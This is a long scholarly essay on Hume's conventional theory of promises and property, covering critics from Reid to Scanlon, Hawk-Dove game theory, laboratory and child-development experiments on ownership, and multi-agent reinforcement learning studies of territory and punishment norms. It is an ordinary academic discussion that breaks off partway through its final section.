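Suppose the workers had also promised the disabled member that they would never drop him. Most people would say they now owed him his share, even if he could do nothing to enforce the promise. Hume would agree, but he would say the promise binds them only because people have a convention of promising. Since 1788, his critics have argued either that promises bind people without a convention, or that the convention is the wrong explanation of why they do.

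Hardly anyone denies that convention settles some things, such as which words and gestures count as a promise. Shiffrin, an American philosopher who rejects the conventional account, says the dispute is about whether the basic duty to keep a promise comes from duties that apply because a social convention exists.

### Reid's social acts

In *Morals*, the fifth of his 1788 essays, Reid divided the operations of the mind into solitary and social ones. A person can see, remember or plan without anyone else knowing, but can't ask a question, give an order or make a promise without expressing it to someone else. Hume had searched the promiser's mind for a private act that could create an obligation. On Reid's view, this was a mistake, because a promise is a transaction between two people.

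Boeker (2021), in *Thomas Reid on Promises and Social Operations of the Human Mind*, argues that for Reid a promise also requires the other person to accept it. If I write to you promising my help, there is no promise until you have accepted and I have learned that you have. You needn't always accept in words, since Reid thought silence could express consent where someone who didn't consent would be expected to object.

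Reid also answered Hume's case of the man who says "I promise" with a secret reservation. This man is bound, although he seems to intend neither to keep his word nor to bind himself. Reid thought the man must intend to bind himself, because nobody can knowingly give his word while willing not to give it, just as nobody can knowingly ask a question while willing not to ask it. The intention to perform is no part of the promise, which is why a liar is bound too. This is a good answer to the "contradictions" that Hume found in the rules of promising, but it doesn't explain why giving one's word should oblige anybody.

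Reid thought that nature had made people able to promise and disposed them to keep their promises. He argued that nobody could have invented social acts and taught them to others, because teaching is itself a social act. People also couldn't have agreed on what their first signs meant without already having signs, so he concluded that they must have started with a natural language of looks and gestures. Hume can accept all of this, since his convention requires people to express their interests to one another somehow. But communicating by looks and gestures doesn't require the ability to promise. Reid himself says that dogs communicate with their masters but can't make promises.

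Reid's better evidence is that children rely on what people tell them before they can know how useful this is. He also challenged Hume to name a tribe in which a borrower could not understand his duty to repay. In 1983, Korn and Korn claimed that the people of Tonga had no practice of promising, but they granted that Tongans swore oaths and kept legal contracts, so Tonga hardly meets Reid's challenge.

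Boeker points out that Reid says little about why someone would keep a promise he would now rather break. A man who has promised his partner not to drink this evening may find that he badly wants to. Reid can say that conscience and a natural fidelity will lead him to keep his word. But Hume wanted to know where such a motive comes from, and Reid answers that God gave it to us.

### Promising as a practice

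In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), Rawls took Hume's side and tried to show how a useful practice could bind someone to a promise even when keeping it does no good. He was answering an objection from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, in which a son makes a promise to his dying father about the estate and nobody else knows about it. Breaking the promise wouldn't weaken anyone's trust in promises, yet the son seems just as bound as if he had promised in public.

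Rawls replied that justifying a practice is different from justifying an action within it. People may argue that chess would be a better game with different rules, but a player can't give this as a reason for making an illegal move. Promising is useful because it lets people settle the future in advance and plan around it, and it can do this only if a promiser gives up the right to reconsider what would be best on the whole. The practice does allow some excuses, such as that keeping the promise would have had terrible consequences. But if a child said he had broken his promise because that was slightly better for everyone, we would think he hadn't learned what a promise is. The son is therefore bound simply "because he promised".

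Rawls credited Hume with this distinction, and it fits Hume's view that a judge should award an estate to the wrong man if the rules require it. But the distinction explains only what the rules of promising require, not why anyone should follow them. Similarly, a chess player who makes an illegal move has broken the rules of chess, but that doesn't explain why he shouldn't break them.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls answered with a principle of fairness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out. Under this principle, a person must do his part under the rules of an institution if the institution is just and he has voluntarily accepted its benefits. Someone who promises uses the practice to get what he wants, so if he breaks his promise he free rides on everyone who keeps theirs. This principle explains the case of the son rather well, since free riding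 is unfair even when it does no damage and nobody finds out.

### Two strangers at a river

T. M. Scanlon thought that the wrong of breaking a promise does not essentially depend on a practice. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) discusses the case he used to show this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A man and a woman who are strangers stand on opposite banks of a river, with his spear on her side and her boomerang on his. He gets her to understand that if she throws back the spear, he will return the boomerang. She does, but he walks off with the spear and leaves the boomerang where it is. He has surely wronged her, even though they share no practice of promising.

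Hume could say that the man is unkind, and that we sympathise with the woman he has tricked. But this would make the wrong depend on how much she needed the boomerang, and Hume insisted that a borrower must repay even a rich miser. Hume could also say that readers have grown up with promises and can't help judging the strangers by the rules they know. This reply is harder to dismiss, because nobody can check how a reader who had never heard of promising would feel.

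Scanlon explained promises with a more general rule, which he called Principle F. It applies to two people, A and B, under these conditions:

- A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something, unless B agrees to release him.
- A knows that B wants to be assured of this.
- A acts in order to give B this assurance, and has good reason to believe that he has succeeded.
- B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions, A intends B to know it, and each is aware of what the other knows.

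A must then do what he led B to expect, unless B releases him or he has a special justification. Warning B that he has changed his mind, or paying for any loss, isn't enough. Scanlon thought people can want assurance even when they have nothing to lose by relying on it. For example, a colleague might ask you not to tell people at his old workplace about something embarrassing he once did. Your promise won't change how he acts, but you would still wrong him by breaking it.

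The obvious difficulty is that B needs a reason to expect anything. The philosophers Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace (2003) set it out in an argument that van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, quotes. If I promise to mow your lawn, it goes roughly like this:

1. You can be sure that I will mow it because Principle F obliges me to only if the principle already obliges me to.
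2. The principle obliges me only if I have led you to expect that I will mow it.
3. So you must already expect me to mow it.
4. You therefore need some other reason to expect it.

Kolodny and Wallace thought that the practice of promising supplies the other reason to expect me to keep my promise. When I promise to mow the lawn, you expect me to do it because people have a duty to support a useful practice. Once you expect it, Principle F gives me a second duty, which I owe to you.

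Van Roojen replies that Principle F doesn't require either the obligation or the assurance to come first. I become obliged and you become assured at the same moment, as long as we both understand the situation. He thinks the real worry is that your belief would be justified only if you already held it, which looks like wishful thinking. He argues that this objection can't be decisive, because it would also rule out other respectable reasoning.

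Even if he is right, this doesn't give you much reason to trust me. If you expect me to mow the lawn, I am obliged to, and your expectation is reasonable. But if you doubt me, I am not obliged to, and your doubt is reasonable too. As in the stag hunt, people need some other reason to trust each other, such as their past dealings or a known practice of keeping promises. The strangers at the river have neither, so the woman may have been rash to throw the spear.

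Scanlon's theory also has trouble with promises that nobody believes. In one of his own examples, a man has borrowed from his friends for years without repaying them. He solemnly promises to repay one more loan, and you give him the money out of pity. Since you don't expect him to repay it, Principle F doesn't oblige him to, and Scanlon accepted this. Hume's account handles the case better, because the debtor is bound by seriously saying the words, even if the lender can tell that he doesn't intend to repay.

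### Whom a broken promise wrongs

Scanlon also objected to practice theories on another ground. If breaking a promise is wrong because it takes advantage of everyone who keeps theirs, all of them should have the same right to complain. But if I promise to meet you for lunch and don't turn up, I owe *you* an apology. Other people may think badly of me, but they can't forgive me on your behalf, and they couldn't have released me from the promise beforehand. Philosophers call this feature of promises *directedness*.

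In the draft paper *‘Trust me’*, Ronquist points out that the theory may even leave out the person who was let down. If you are a notorious promise-breaker, you have contributed nothing to the practice, so I might owe it to thousands of strangers, but not to you, to keep my promise to meet you for lunch.

Ronquist nonetheless defends a conventional account, arguing that the promise-breaker is a free rider after all, but mainly on the trust of the person he promised. He doesn't always get anything else in return for his promise, but he normally gets her trust. Trusting him is also a contribution, because she makes herself vulnerable to him, and promises would be useless if nobody was willing to do this.

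Suppose my best friend promises to come to my birthday party. I believe her because I know her, and it makes no difference to me whether strangers keep their promises. She has benefited only from my trust, so she owes it only to me to come. A stranger who makes me a promise may also benefit from a general climate of trust that other people have created. Ronquist suggests that this climate is more like a background condition, as roads are for a hospital. Patients need roads to get there, but we don't usually count the road builders among those who contribute to health care.

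This solution works neatly for promises between friends, and it also covers the untrustworthy borrower, who gets the money even though he isn't trusted. But Ronquist has to accept that someone who gains nothing from a promise, not even trust, might break it without wronging anybody. It seems odd that a suspicious person should have a weaker claim than a trusting one when both have accepted the same promise.

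The solution also gives the convention a much smaller role. Ronquist thinks promising could survive among friends even if most people usually broke their promises. The practice is still needed to explain why people think saying "I promise" creates an obligation, when saying a spell doesn't make anything levitate. But the wrong in breaking a promise is now exploiting someone's trust, which is close to Scanlon's view.

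Other philosophers take directedness as basic. Like Reid, they think people can bind themselves to one another directly, though they usually explain this power by its value rather than by God's design. David Owens, for example, argues that people want authority over what others do. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require it of you, which I may want even if I already know you will drive me. Ronquist objects that a power doesn't exist just because it would be useful. Promises that the recipient could sell to someone else might be valuable, but in a society with no law or custom of selling them, nobody would know what such a promise meant.

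Margaret Gilbert holds that a promise is a joint commitment, which two people make together by openly expressing their readiness to be committed. Neither of them has made a personal decision that he could revise alone.

### What Hume was explaining

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims that conventional theories often combine. The first is that promises couldn't exist without a convention, just as nobody could hit a home run without baseball. The second is that promises bind people because of some prior duty to the convention or its members. Rawls made both claims in 1971, but Hume made only the first.

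Cohon argues that Hume is explaining how interest, sympathy and upbringing lead people to disapprove of promise-breaking. On her reading, he isn't trying to justify the duty to keep promises by deriving it from a deeper principle, such as fairness or the public good. He doesn't have to prove that the disapproval is correct, because vice, in his theory, depends on people's impartial feelings.

Hume's account avoids the directedness objection in its usual form. Rawls's principle of fairness implies that a broken promise wrongs everyone who has kept theirs. Hume has no such principle, so he needs to explain only why people feel that the person let down has a special complaint. He can say that they share her resentment, as they share the resentment of a man whose coat has been stolen.

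Cohon's reading also helps answer van Roojen's objection to practice theories. The objection is that if a promise binds only because a practice already exists, the first people to make promises had no duty to keep them, and must have kept them because they mistakenly thought they did. But Hume's first promisers needn't have made that mistake, because they kept their word so that others would trust them again.

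The strangers at the river are still a problem for Hume, who has to say that they couldn't have made a real promise. He also has little to say to the sensible knave. A principle like Rawls's is at least meant to give the knave a reason to keep his word, though a knave may not care about fairness either.

### Promises in the laboratory

If Hume was explaining what moves people to keep their word, experiments can test parts of his explanation. The economist Christoph Vanberg ran one such experiment in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). People exchanged messages in pairs, and then one of each pair could either keep more money or make a choice that was likely to help the other. Many promised to help. Before they chose, Vanberg gave some of them a new partner, who didn't know about the switch. The person choosing could read the messages the new partner had exchanged with someone else.

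Some people therefore faced a partner who expected help because of a promise somebody else had made. People were more likely to help when the promise was their own. If they kept promises only to avoid disappointing others, it should not have mattered who had made the promise.

But expectations also seem to matter. In *Promises and Expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied how much the promisee expected and found that people were more likely to keep a promise when they thought the promisee was counting on it.

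Neither experiment can show whether Hume or Reid was right about where promising comes from, because every participant had grown up with promises. Vanberg's result doesn't necessarily count against Scanlon, because Principle F applies only to expectations that a person has created himself. Someone with a new partner hadn't created that partner's expectations, so Scanlon could say that he had no promise to keep.

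## Property conventions in game theory and the laboratory (1973 to today)

Biologists can test part of Hume's account of property on animals that have no idea of justice. Hume claimed that each person can gain by leaving others' possessions alone, as long as the others do the same. In game theory terms, respect for possession can be an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own conduct.

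Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain, as driving on the right is in France, because anyone who switched sides alone would soon crash. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. Hume's two farmers are in such an equilibrium when neither helps the other and both lose their harvests, because in a single season neither would gain by being the only one to help.

### Hawks and doves

In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price tried to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death over food or territory. The Hawk-Dove game grew out of their work. Two equally strong animals want the same thing. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. Suppose that the prize is worth 4 and an injury costs 6:

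- If two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 6, so each gets −1 on average.
- If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0.
- If two doves meet, they share the prize or settle it by luck, and each gets 2 on average.

A hawk does well among doves, but among hawks a dove does better, getting 0 rather than −1. If *p* is the proportion of hawks, a hawk averages 4 − 5*p* and a dove averages 2 − 2*p*. These are equal when *p* is 2/3, and every animal then averages 2/3. A population of doves would average 2, so the animals lose two thirds of what they could have had by fighting.

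Now suppose that one of the two always holds the thing first, and that each animal is the holder half the time. Biologists call the rule "fight if you hold it, yield if you do not" the *bourgeois* strategy. If everyone follows it, nobody ever fights, and each gets 4 as a holder and 0 as an intruder, an average of 2. A single individual who behaves differently does worse:

| Strategy among followers of the rule | Payoff as holder | Payoff as intruder | Average |
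|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always hawk | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Always dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The rule can also start with only a few followers. In a population where two thirds play hawk, every strategy averages a payoff of 2/3, so the first followers lose nothing when they meet anyone else, and they average 2 when they meet one another. The rule is therefore easier to start than an exchange of help at harvest, where whoever helps first risks losing his labour.

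This is a good model of how a convention can work without promises or a ruler, but it differs from Hume's account in why the parties comply. Hume's parties leave others' goods alone so that others will keep leaving theirs alone. In the Hawk-Dove game, the intruder yields because the holder would otherwise fight him on the spot. The rule therefore doesn't protect a holder who can't fight, such as one of Hume's weak creatures.

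It also depends on how harmful fighting is. If the prize were worth 8 and an injury still took away 6, two hawks would get 1 each, and an intruder would do better to fight than to yield. Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, shows that the rule is stable when an injury takes away more than the prize is worth, even if very few people own anything. If there is one plot of land for every nine people, a person is the owner in about one dispute in ten, on Yee's formula. With the original payoffs, someone who respects possession then averages 0.4, while a lone hawk averages −0.5.

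These averages assume that everyone has the same chance of owning land. A man who never owns any gets 0 every time, and he yields only because fighting would be worse. The biologist Alan Grafen pointed out that such a man may eventually have no reason to respect the rule, which he called the "desperado effect". If a man will starve without the land, he has little more to lose by fighting for it. The desperado effect is a reasonable explanation of why respect for property breaks down in Hume's examples of shipwreck and famine.

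### Why the holder keeps the thing

The opposite rule, "yield if you hold it, fight if you do not", works equally well in this game. If everyone follows it, each again averages 2, a lone hawk gets 1.5 and a lone dove gets 1. Someone who followed the bourgeois rule there would get only 0.5, because he would fight whenever he held something and share whenever he didn't. If a population is split between the two rules, people who follow the more common one do better.

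Self-interest therefore explains why people need a rule, but not why they nearly always choose the one that favours the holder. Hume faced the same problem and appealed to the imagination to solve it, as in his example of the umpire and the three bottles of wine.

The economist Robert Sugden develops this part of Hume's theory in *Spontaneous Order* (1989), which begins with an unwritten rule in a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. Whoever was first onto a stretch of shore after high tide could gather the driftwood into piles, and if he put two stones on top of a pile, everyone treated it as his. He lost it if he left it there for two more high tides. Nobody planned this rule, and many other rules would also have kept the peace.

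Sugden argues in *Spontaneous order*, in passages quoted by Collins, that people coordinate by relying on a shared sense of what is prominent. Two English drivers keep left because each has seen other people do so and knows that the other has too. Sugden thinks a theorist who leaves out this shared experience discards the information the drivers need. His view is very close to Hume's, though experience can't explain how the first drivers chose a side.

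Other animals seem to favour the holder as well. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2021) reports that Hanna Kokko and colleagues (2006) surveyed 100 papers on animal contests and found 84 species that followed the bourgeois rule and only one that followed the reverse. Spiders and salamanders are unlikely to have the kind of imagination Hume had in mind, so the pattern probably has other causes too.

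The simple game ends after a single contest, so it leaves out the later contests over the same thing. Under the reverse rule, whoever takes a thing becomes its holder and must give it up to the next arrival, so nobody keeps anything long enough to use it. A farmer would have no reason to plant a field that he must surrender to the first stranger who wants it. This argument is strong for fields and nests but weaker for food, which an animal can eat at once.

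Another possibility is that holders care more about the thing than intruders do. Eswaran and Neary (2011), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, suggest that natural selection gave people a sense of owning what they possess first or produce themselves. Someone with this sense will fight harder to keep a thing than an intruder will to take it, so intruders do well to yield. This would partly vindicate Lord Kames against Hume.

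In some situations, however, the reverse rule has the advantage. Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, ran simulations in which each player visited another and learned from experience how to behave as a host and as a visitor. When players visited one another at random, the two rules evolved equally often. When they could also learn whom to visit, the reverse rule usually won, probably because players kept returning to hosts who gave way and so learned to be aggressive as visitors.

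Foley and colleagues compare this with how people treat guests, and infer that the prevalence of ownership is not mainly a matter of convention. That doesn't follow if "convention" has Hume's meaning, because a rule can still be a convention when the imagination or a fondness for one's own things, for example, explains why people settled on it.

### What the models leave out

The American philosopher David Lewis revived interest in Hume's account in 1969, but his definition of a convention doesn't fit the Hawk-Dove game. Lewis required each person to want the others to conform. Drivers want this, but an intruder who is about to yield would prefer the holder to break the rule and yield too, because the intruder would then get 2 instead of 0.

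Sugden counts any stable equilibrium as a convention if the game has another. Peter Vanderschraaf, whose models of reputation and of sharing with the vulnerable also start from Hume, defines conventions using *correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, people base their behaviour on something they can observe, such as a coin toss or who is holding the coat, and nobody gains by ignoring it. He adds that people must know this about one another, much as Hume requires them to express their common interest and not merely have it.

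These definitions make Hume's idea more precise, but the bourgeois rule explains respect for possession better than it explains property. If a thief gets away with my coat, he becomes the holder and I become the intruder, so under the rule he fights and I yield. Hume's rule of present possession has the same defect. For there to be property, people must be able to say that a coat is mine while someone else is wearing it.

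The model also assumes that everyone can see who the holder is. Yee describes an experiment in which the biologist Larry Gilbert let two male swallowtail butterflies occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in a dark room on the other days. After a couple of weeks, each chased away every intruder, usually with little trouble. Gilbert then released them both on the same day, and they fought for many minutes and seriously injured each other. He never published the study, because a virus killed his butterflies before he could finish it, but it illustrates the problem well, since both butterflies were following the rule. People have similar trouble with Hume's hunted hare, and they need further rules, or a court, to settle who counts as the holder.

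Finally, nobody in the model approves or disapproves of what others do. A third butterfly has no reason to care who gets the hilltop, whereas Hume's bystander blames a thief who has taken nothing from him. An intruder in the model would also have no reason to leave a coat alone while its owner was asleep. Sugden tries to fill the gap with psychology from outside the game. He argues, plausibly, that people come to resent those who break an established convention at their expense, and that others share the disapproval.

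People seem to have some such motive. Fabbri and colleagues mention experiments in which one person can take money from another who can't retaliate. Many take less than they could, which fear of a fight can't explain.

### Tokens, patches and thefts

Fabbri and colleagues tested whether possession is especially good at settling disputes or whether any visible difference would work as well. They had 474 people in Rome, mostly students, play a Hawk-Dove game for money. The players sat in groups of six and met a random member of their group in each of 30 rounds. Two hawks lost 25 tokens each, a hawk took 50 from a dove, and two doves got 15 each. The instructions never mentioned property or possession.

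Before each contest, the experimenters gave the two players different roles, in one of five ways:

- **Gift:** the computer gave the 50 tokens to one player at random.
- **Labour:** the tokens went to whoever positioned more sliders on a screen in one minute.
- **Treasure:** the tokens went to whoever first found and entered a code hidden behind one of 25 squares.
- **Random colour:** the computer labelled one player red and the other blue, and nobody held the tokens.
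- **Earned colour:** the players hunted for the same kind of code, but the winner got only a colour.

Almost none of the groups with random colours settled on a clear pattern, although in theory "red fights and blue yields" would have worked as well as any rule about possession. When one player held the tokens, groups moved only toward the rule that favoured the holder. Holders fought hardest for tokens they had won by working, and somewhat less hard for treasure they had found. Players who had received the tokens as a gift were less willing to fight for them.

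This is good evidence for Hume's view that some rules come to mind much more easily than others. A holder already has a visible connection with the tokens, whereas red has no more connection with them than blue has. The results for earned colours are harder to explain on Hume's view, because players with an earned colour held nothing, yet their groups coordinated about as well as those in the labour and treasure conditions. Other players evidently thought that winning a fair contest gave someone a claim, which is closer to Locke's view, or to the ordinary idea that people deserve what they work for.

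DeScioli and Wilson (2011), in *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, tested whether people would respect possession without being able to talk about it. Participants controlled figures on a screen that could gather food and fight over it, and the food was worth real money. When the food grew in patches, whoever reached a patch first was more likely to win a fight there. When it was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and the first to arrive had no such advantage. This fits Hume's claim that people have no use for rules of property where they have little to quarrel about.

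Property is useful for trade as well as for avoiding fights. In an experiment reported in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) gave each participant a field, which produced red and blue items, and a house, where the items turned into cash. Someone working alone could earn 30 or 26 cents, depending on his type, while a pair who each specialised in one colour and traded could earn 90 and 80 cents. Participants had to discover for themselves, while talking in a chat room, that they could trade and that they could take items from other people's fields and houses.

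In experiments by Kimbrough and colleagues, some groups stopped stealing and became much richer, while others never did. Property emerged when people formed a group, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded the others that everyone would benefit from an end to theft, and then didn't steal themselves. Giving people ways to protect their goods made matters worse on average. In a later version, Jaworski and Wilson (*Go West Young Man*, 2013) let participants move to new regions. Those who moved were often people who wanted secure property, and theft almost disappeared among them, while those who stayed remained poor. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on who is in the group, which Hume's general account of human nature tends to hide.

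In *Learning to Respect Property by Refashioning Theft into Trade*, Kimbrough (2011) used simulations to predict what would happen when theft was possible. The software was designed to copy how people had behaved when their goods were safe. When all eight participants were together from the start, the predictions failed because participants in five of the six sessions invented a convention of mutual taking. One participant proposed that the fields should be "fairgame" but that nobody should take anything from a house. One person could then leave spare red items in their field for another to take, and take spare blue items from the other's field.

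This turned theft into a form of exchange. It also shows how much people can vary the details without changing the purpose of the rules, since everyone still needed one place where his things were safe. When Kimbrough made the same convention available to the software, the software adopted it and again matched how people behaved.

### What children think

Psychologists have tested young children, who know very little about law, on several of the principles that Hume and Locke discussed. Ori Friedman and Karen Neary (2008) told preschoolers about a boy and a girl who played with the same toy, one after the other. The children tended to say that the toy belonged to whoever had played with it first.

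Children also give labour a lot of weight. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues (2010) had preschoolers and adults make new objects out of modelling clay that belonged to someone else. The children were more likely than the adults to think that the maker now owned the clay. Philippe Rochat and colleagues (2014) asked 176 children, aged three and five, which of two dolls should have an object they were fighting over. The children came from seven very different communities on three continents. Their answers were most consistent when one doll had made the object, and less consistent when one had merely touched it first.

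Young children find gifts harder to understand. Peter Blake and Paul Harris (2009) found that the youngest children often thought a toy still belonged to its first owner after he had given it away. By about five, most accepted that a gift transfers ownership and a theft doesn't. Hume thought that even adults have trouble imagining a transfer of ownership.

Federico Rossano and colleagues (2011) had a puppet try to take things that belonged to the child or to someone else. Two-year-olds protested mainly when the things were their own, but three-year-olds also protested on behalf of the other person. This matches the order in Hume's account, where people first respect property out of interest and later, out of sympathy, disapprove when a stranger's property is taken. But three-year-olds have often heard adults say "that's not yours", so the change may come from teaching as much as from sympathy.

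### Did they bring property with them?

The same difficulty affects all the experiments with people. Hume was explaining how people without any idea of property could have acquired one, but every participant grew up with property. When Italian students let the holder keep his tokens, they may have been following a rule they learned as small children.

Some evidence suggests that they do bring such habits with them. *Security of Property as a Public Good* reports an experiment on theft in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. Participants from countries with more trust, or where people felt safer, were more likely to refrain from stealing at the start. The rules of the experiment also made a difference, but the influence of participants' backgrounds makes it hard to say how much of a convention they created in the laboratory and how much they brought with them.

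Bart Wilson, an economist who took part in several of these experiments, admits that he has not recreated the "Big Bang of property". He thinks the interesting question is why people apply the idea of stealing to coloured shapes on a screen. In *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* (2015), he counts the words that 480 participants typed in 60 sessions. The instructions did not mention right and wrong, but participants used "steal" and related words 397 times in about 175,000 words, roughly fifty times as often as in ordinary American English.

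Wilson concludes that property can't be merely a solution to a coordination problem. On his view, people already have a sense of what is right, which they could never fully put into words, and they state a rule only when somebody violates that sense. Following Adam Smith, he argues that people resent losing what they have in their hands and that others share their resentment. The rule about houses and fields comes later. This reverses Hume's order, in which the convention comes first.

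He supports it with an experiment about whaling. Participants hunted circles on a screen, and if two of them caught the same 60-cent circle, each got only 15 cents and the rest was lost. When the circles were slow and easy to catch, groups readily adopted a rule that whalers had used, under which a whale belonged to a boat only while the boat's line held it. American whalers hunting the more dangerous sperm whale had switched to a rule that gave the whale to whoever first got a marked harpoon into it, but participants did not reliably make this switch when the circles became fast and hard to catch. Wilson's explanation is that people sympathise more easily with someone who loses a whale he has already caught than with someone who loses one he only hoped to catch, because the first loss hurts more.

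He also mentions an experiment he ran with Joy Buchanan on goods that anyone could copy without depriving their producer of them. In the condition with no protection, participants typed 5,183 words and never used "steal" or any of its forms. At the rate in the other experiments, they would have used the word about twelve times. This answers the worry about upbringing fairly well. If participants were only repeating what they had learned outside the laboratory, some would probably have called copying theft, as film and music companies do.

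Wilson also declines to say that the butterfly on its hilltop has property. In *The Meaning of Property in Things* (2018), he calls property a custom that all humans and no other animals have. The reason, according to a post on Oxford University Press's blog, is that when I say "this is mine", I rely on other people to think of it as "yours" and leave it alone. An intruding butterfly only has to be unwilling to fight. Hume would agree, since he thought property was a moral relation, so the objection applies more to the biologists' model than to him.

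His disagreement with Hume about which came first is harder to settle. People may well have resented losing things before they had any rules. Hume could accept that and give the same reply as to Reid, that resentment alone doesn't determine who owns what. Kimbrough's sessions support Hume on this point. In Wilson's other experiments, participants complained of stealing when someone took items from their fields, but in the sessions with mutual taking, people put items in their fields so that others would take them.

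## Property and punishment among artificial learning agents (2017 to 2026)

People in laboratory experiments on property grew up with property, but some artificial agents start without any ideas at all. Researchers train them by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent acts at random at first, receives a numerical reward for some actions, and gradually does more of whatever raised its reward. A *language model* is instead trained on huge amounts of human writing until it can produce language, then trained further to behave as its developer wants. By the time it is used in an experiment, it has already been trained on many accounts of theft, contracts and overfishing. Agents that learn only from rewards therefore give a cleaner test of whether a convention can arise from nothing, while language models can express an interest in words, as Hume's parties sometimes do.

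### Apples and territory

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents in a simulated orchard and rewarded each one only for the apples it collected. Apples grew back faster when there were other apples nearby. An empty spot took about ten steps on average to regrow with five or more apples nearby, and about a hundred with one or two. With none, it stayed empty until the game restarted, which happened every 1,000 steps. An agent could also fire a beam that removed anyone it hit for 25 steps. Firing took time and earned the shooter no reward, but the target couldn't collect apples while it was away.

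For about the first 900 games, apples were plentiful and the agents learned to ignore the beam, which gained them nothing. Then they became so good at finding apples that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. The harvest began to recover from about the 1,500th game, because the agents had learned that removing a rival left more apples for themselves. They fired the beam more and more, even when apples were plentiful, and the harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer agents picking apples at any moment, because others were out of the game.

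In another version, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, harvested it sustainably, and collected more apples than any of the others typically did. The other eleven exhausted most of the remaining orchard. An agent alone in a small orchard also learned to harvest sustainably. The explanation may be that an agent gains from leaving an apple on the tree only if no other agent will take it, which is much the same point Hume made about industry.

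But the armed agent held its territory by force, not by convention, because only the eleven unarmed agents showed restraint. Their only gain from staying out was that they avoided losing 25 steps, and the armed agent gave up nothing in return, since it could enter their part of the orchard at any time. They were like Hume's weak creatures, who keep only what the strong let them keep. Even the bourgeois strategy is closer to Hume's convention, because each animal sometimes holds and sometimes yields.

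Giving every agent the beam didn't produce a convention either. On maps with walled regions and a single entrance to each, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. Where one region was more fertile than the rest, the other agents never caught up. After 3,000 games on the open map, each agent did better by using the beam, whatever the others did, although the group would have collected the most if seven of the twelve agents had not used it. Like Hume's two farmers, the agents were in an equilibrium that was bad for the group.

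Perolat and colleagues designed the orchard, the beam and the agents' self-interest, but they gave the agents no rule about territory and did not train them on human text, so the agents discovered territory themselves. However, the agents could not bargain or tell one another what they wanted, and Hume thought this kind of communication turned a shared interest into a convention.

### Learning to punish

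Unlike Hume's bystander, the agents in the orchard had no reason to punish one agent for what it had done to another. Later experiments gave agents such a reason. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), groups of eight agents gathered 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, and an agent that ate it got only 1 point for each further berry, starting 100 steps later. Because of the delay, agents without any rule never learned which berry caused the loss.

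In a second condition, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the other agents' view. An agent that hit a marked agent with a beam gained 15 points, and the target lost 35. If the target was unmarked, it still lost 35 points, but the shooter lost 20. The agents first learned to punish marked agents, and then learned to avoid the berry.

A third condition added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents avoided the poison better with this "silly rule", probably because it gave them more chances to learn about punishment early on. They also kept punishing accurately, while some groups with only the useful rule went back to punishing innocent agents. The silly rule raised the group's total earnings only in the middle stages of learning, since every correct punishment still lowered that total by 20 points.

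This is an interesting suggestion about why societies keep rules that seem pointless, but it leaves out most of what Hume wanted to explain about how justice begins. Köster and colleagues wrote the rules, marked the offenders and rewarded the punishers. They compare their setup to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules and private people enforced them. The bystanders punished to earn 15 points, not out of sympathy. An agent also benefits from avoiding poison whatever the others eat, whereas the benefit of leaving other people's goods alone depends on what others do.

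In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues let the agents settle what the rule would be. The agents could plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half got twice as much from green. All of them gained if everyone planted the same colour, but the best colour differed between the two halves, and each agent had an incentive to eat berries rather than plant them.

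Every agent could see a record of who had punished whom, and used it to predict what the group would punish next. Each agent received a small extra reward for punishing what the group punished, and a larger penalty for punishing anything else. Groups of these agents settled on one colour more often than groups of ordinary agents did, and earned more. Small accidents in early behaviour grew into firm rules, and some groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred to red or green.

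This fits Hume's view that people need some settled rule more than they need any particular one, although here chance selected the rule, a role Hume gave to the imagination. The designers supplied the public record, which gave the agents some of the mutual knowledge that Hume's convention requires. They also supplied the extra reward, which took the place of upbringing by giving the agents a motive to punish with the group before the group had any rule, whereas in Hume's account interest comes before upbringing.

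The result was also rather fragile. In a related game about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed did less well. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the agents keep revising their idea of the rule throughout training, earnings rose sharply and then fell, possibly because agents forget a rule once nobody breaks it and they stop seeing it enforced.

### Working out the rules from conduct

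People often learn a rule without seeing anyone punished. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that assume the other agents share a set of rules and try to work out what those rules are. One possible property rule forbade agents to enter a square with apples on land marked as someone else's. The marks had no other effect.

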